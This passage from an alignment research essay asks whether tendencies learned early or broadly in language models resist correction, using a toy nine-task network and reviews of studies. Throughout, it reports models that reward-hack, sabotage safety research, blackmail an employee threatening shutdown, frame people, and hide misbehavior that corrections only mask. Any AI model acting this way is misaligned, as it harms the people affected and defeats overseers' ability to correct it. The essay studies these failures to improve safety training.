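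Both examples are only illustrations. The nine-task network has a single layer of weights, so it has no competing pathways, and a language model's tendencies don't divide neatly into a shared part and a part for each task. But the example offers a way to interpret experiments on language models, which often find that a correction works in one setting and not in another.

### Narrow lessons that spread

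Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it with a very small change to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They added an adapter, a small trainable supplement, to each of nine layers, and each adapter could change its layer's output along only one direction.

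The same researchers then asked why the model learns to misbehave broadly when the training data require misbehavior in only one field. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) showed that a model can learn to misbehave only in that field, but the researchers had to add a penalty for changing its answers in other fields. The broad solution fitted the harmful examples with smaller changes to the weights than the narrow one, and random noise disrupted it less.

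The nine-task network behaves in a similar way. Suppose all its weights are zero, and the developers train it to output 1 on task 1 alone. Half the change goes into u and half into v_1, so the other eight tasks now produce 0.5. To keep those eight at zero, the network needs u at 0.1, v_1 at 0.9 and the other eight v weights at −0.1 each. This weight vector has length 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the broad solution. The narrow solution is larger because its weights must also cancel the effect of u on the other eight tasks.

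Emergent misalignment is mixed evidence for the safety argument. Broad tendencies seem to have an advantage over narrow ones, but the model learned this tendency after pretraining and post-training, so the advantage cannot come from early fine-tuning. Pretraining may still have made the tendency easier to learn. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that fine-tuning reuses the functions that individual units acquired in pretraining. An adapter that changes so little probably strengthens something already in the model.

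A broad tendency may also be easier to find. Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted the direction of internal activity associated with misalignment from one fine-tuned model. Removing that direction from other models' activity largely stopped their misbehavior, even when those models had trained on different harmful data. In terms of the nine tasks, they had found something like u and could suppress it without correcting each task separately.

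Changing how the model trains on the harmful data has been less successful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one kind of data. None improved the model's general behavior while fitting the training data equally well. Restoring the learning rate did much to repair image classifiers that had trained on blurred pictures, but those classifiers were then training on good data, while this model's later data teach the harmful behavior.

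Mixing in harmless examples from other fields should help, because it corresponds to continued training on the other eight tasks, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examined the disagreement with two sizes of Qwen-2.5 and traced much of it to how models were tested, since longer test prompts substantially changed how misaligned a model appeared. A model that passes with one style of prompt may therefore fail with another, as we would expect if the tendency were masked.

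### Corrections that hold only in some contexts

An experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), came closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant for safety research.

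The researchers then gave the model standard safety training, which consisted of conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also worked better, and largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehavior.

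This matches the pattern in the nine-task example, because safety training covered some contexts and the tendency survived in others. Again the model had learned the tendency late, after all of pretraining, so its survival is not evidence that early learning resists change. The experiment differs from the example, though, in that later training did not keep rewarding misbehavior in the uncorrected contexts. The misbehavior may have survived there only because safety training did not reach it.

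Other experiments support the same conclusion. Qureshi summarizes an interview with Owain Evans, whose research group discovered emergent misalignment. In the group's later experiments, corrective fine-tuning and mixing good examples into the harmful data both hid the misbehavior without eliminating it. It returned when the context resembled the one in which the model had learned it.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on what makes a correction spread. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that the employee about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

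Kutasov and colleagues considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of conversations without tools. They suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including many stories about AIs that turn on people, in situations that safety training has not covered. They found a hint of this in the sabotage scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI was not called Claude. Part of the correction therefore seemed to depend on the AI being called Claude.

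Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted temptation reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the answers so that the assistant also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate audits for misbehavior in other situations.

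A very different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice, did better. Three million tokens of these conversations lowered the rate in the original tests about as much as 85 million tokens of test-like cases had, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for it, the rate was 19%.

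The nine-task example explains only part of this. It predicts that correcting more kinds of tasks will weaken the shared tendency, and Kutasov and colleagues did find that variety helps. Adding descriptions of tools to conversations made safety training more effective in the dilemmas, even though the model never needed the tools. But the example doesn't explain why including reasons made a difference. In its terms, advice with good reasons changed u, while examples of good behavior alone mostly changed v_1.

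Pretraining is far larger than safety training and covers far more situations, so it may be the only stage that taught the model anything about the situation at hand. This could explain why a model would fall back on pretraining where safety training is thin, even if early learning is not especially persistent. Later training can also change pretraining's influence. When Kutasov and colleagues further trained a pretrained model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target blackmail.

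Anthropic's later experience suggests that such broad effects are hard to achieve reliably. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so developers are less likely to spot a masked tendency by reading what a model writes.

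### Removed, or only hidden?

Some late corrections carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, excessive agreement with users and compliance with jailbreaks. For each problem, the agents proposed and tested training methods, using about half an hour of training on one processor per attempt. The best methods greatly reduced the problem. They also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

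Deception and excessive agreement can appear in almost any conversation, so they are fairly broad tendencies. If breadth or early learning made them nearly impossible to change, half an hour of training should not have achieved much. However, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that it did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. That test matters most for the safety argument, because those other tasks would reinforce a useful tendency. In the nine-task example, if the developers correct task 1 alone and then resume training on the other eight, u rises from 0.4 to about 0.84 and the output on task 1 climbs back to about 0.44.

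Good scores also don't show that a tendency is gone. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The same doubt applies to tendencies, though they differ from facts, and to both early and late learning.

None of these experiments varied when a model learned a shared tendency. Soligo and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues, and Kutasov and colleagues all taught or corrected behavior after pretraining, and they compared broad lessons with narrow ones or one kind of correction with another. Their results are evidence about whether breadth makes a tendency hard to remove, but they don't test whether learning it early does.

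Researchers could separate the two by varying breadth as well as timing. Early in training, they would teach a small language model one harmless habit that helps in many kinds of task and another that helps in only one. Late in training, they would teach it a second such pair. After matching the habits in strength, they would correct each one in a single kind of task and check whether it still appeared in other kinds, once with continued support from the other tasks and once without. If the broad habits survived equally well whether the model had learned them early or late, the safety argument would not need its first two premises.

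### The same protection for good habits

These mechanisms apply to good tendencies as well as bad ones. If early or broad learning is hard to remove, developers can use this to make honesty or restraint last. In the interview that Qureshi summarizes, Evans suggested that the effects of narrow training on good behavior might spread in the same way as those of narrow training on bad behavior. Kutasov and colleagues' advice examples seem to be a case of this. In Minder and colleagues' models, the benefit from reflections on values also persisted through further training.

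Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and that models trained on the documents stayed ahead of a model that was not. But the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behavior, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The experiment shows that the two kinds of training work well together, but it did not test whether the documents' benefits would last through training that rewarded something else.

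Suppose the shared response in the nine-task example is a good habit, such as honesty, and someone fine-tunes the model to drop it in one task without training on the others. The shared weight falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the habit loses half its strength in the other eight tasks. Damage to a shared habit in one task can therefore spread to the rest, much as in emergent misalignment. Continued training on the other tasks prevents this, which may be why mixing safety examples into later fine-tuning protected the models in Minder and colleagues' study.

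Later training may therefore reinforce good and bad habits to different degrees. It rewards persistence whenever persisting helps a model finish a task, even if developers didn't plan for this. But it rewards a model for obeying an instruction to stop only if developers have included situations in which someone gives one.
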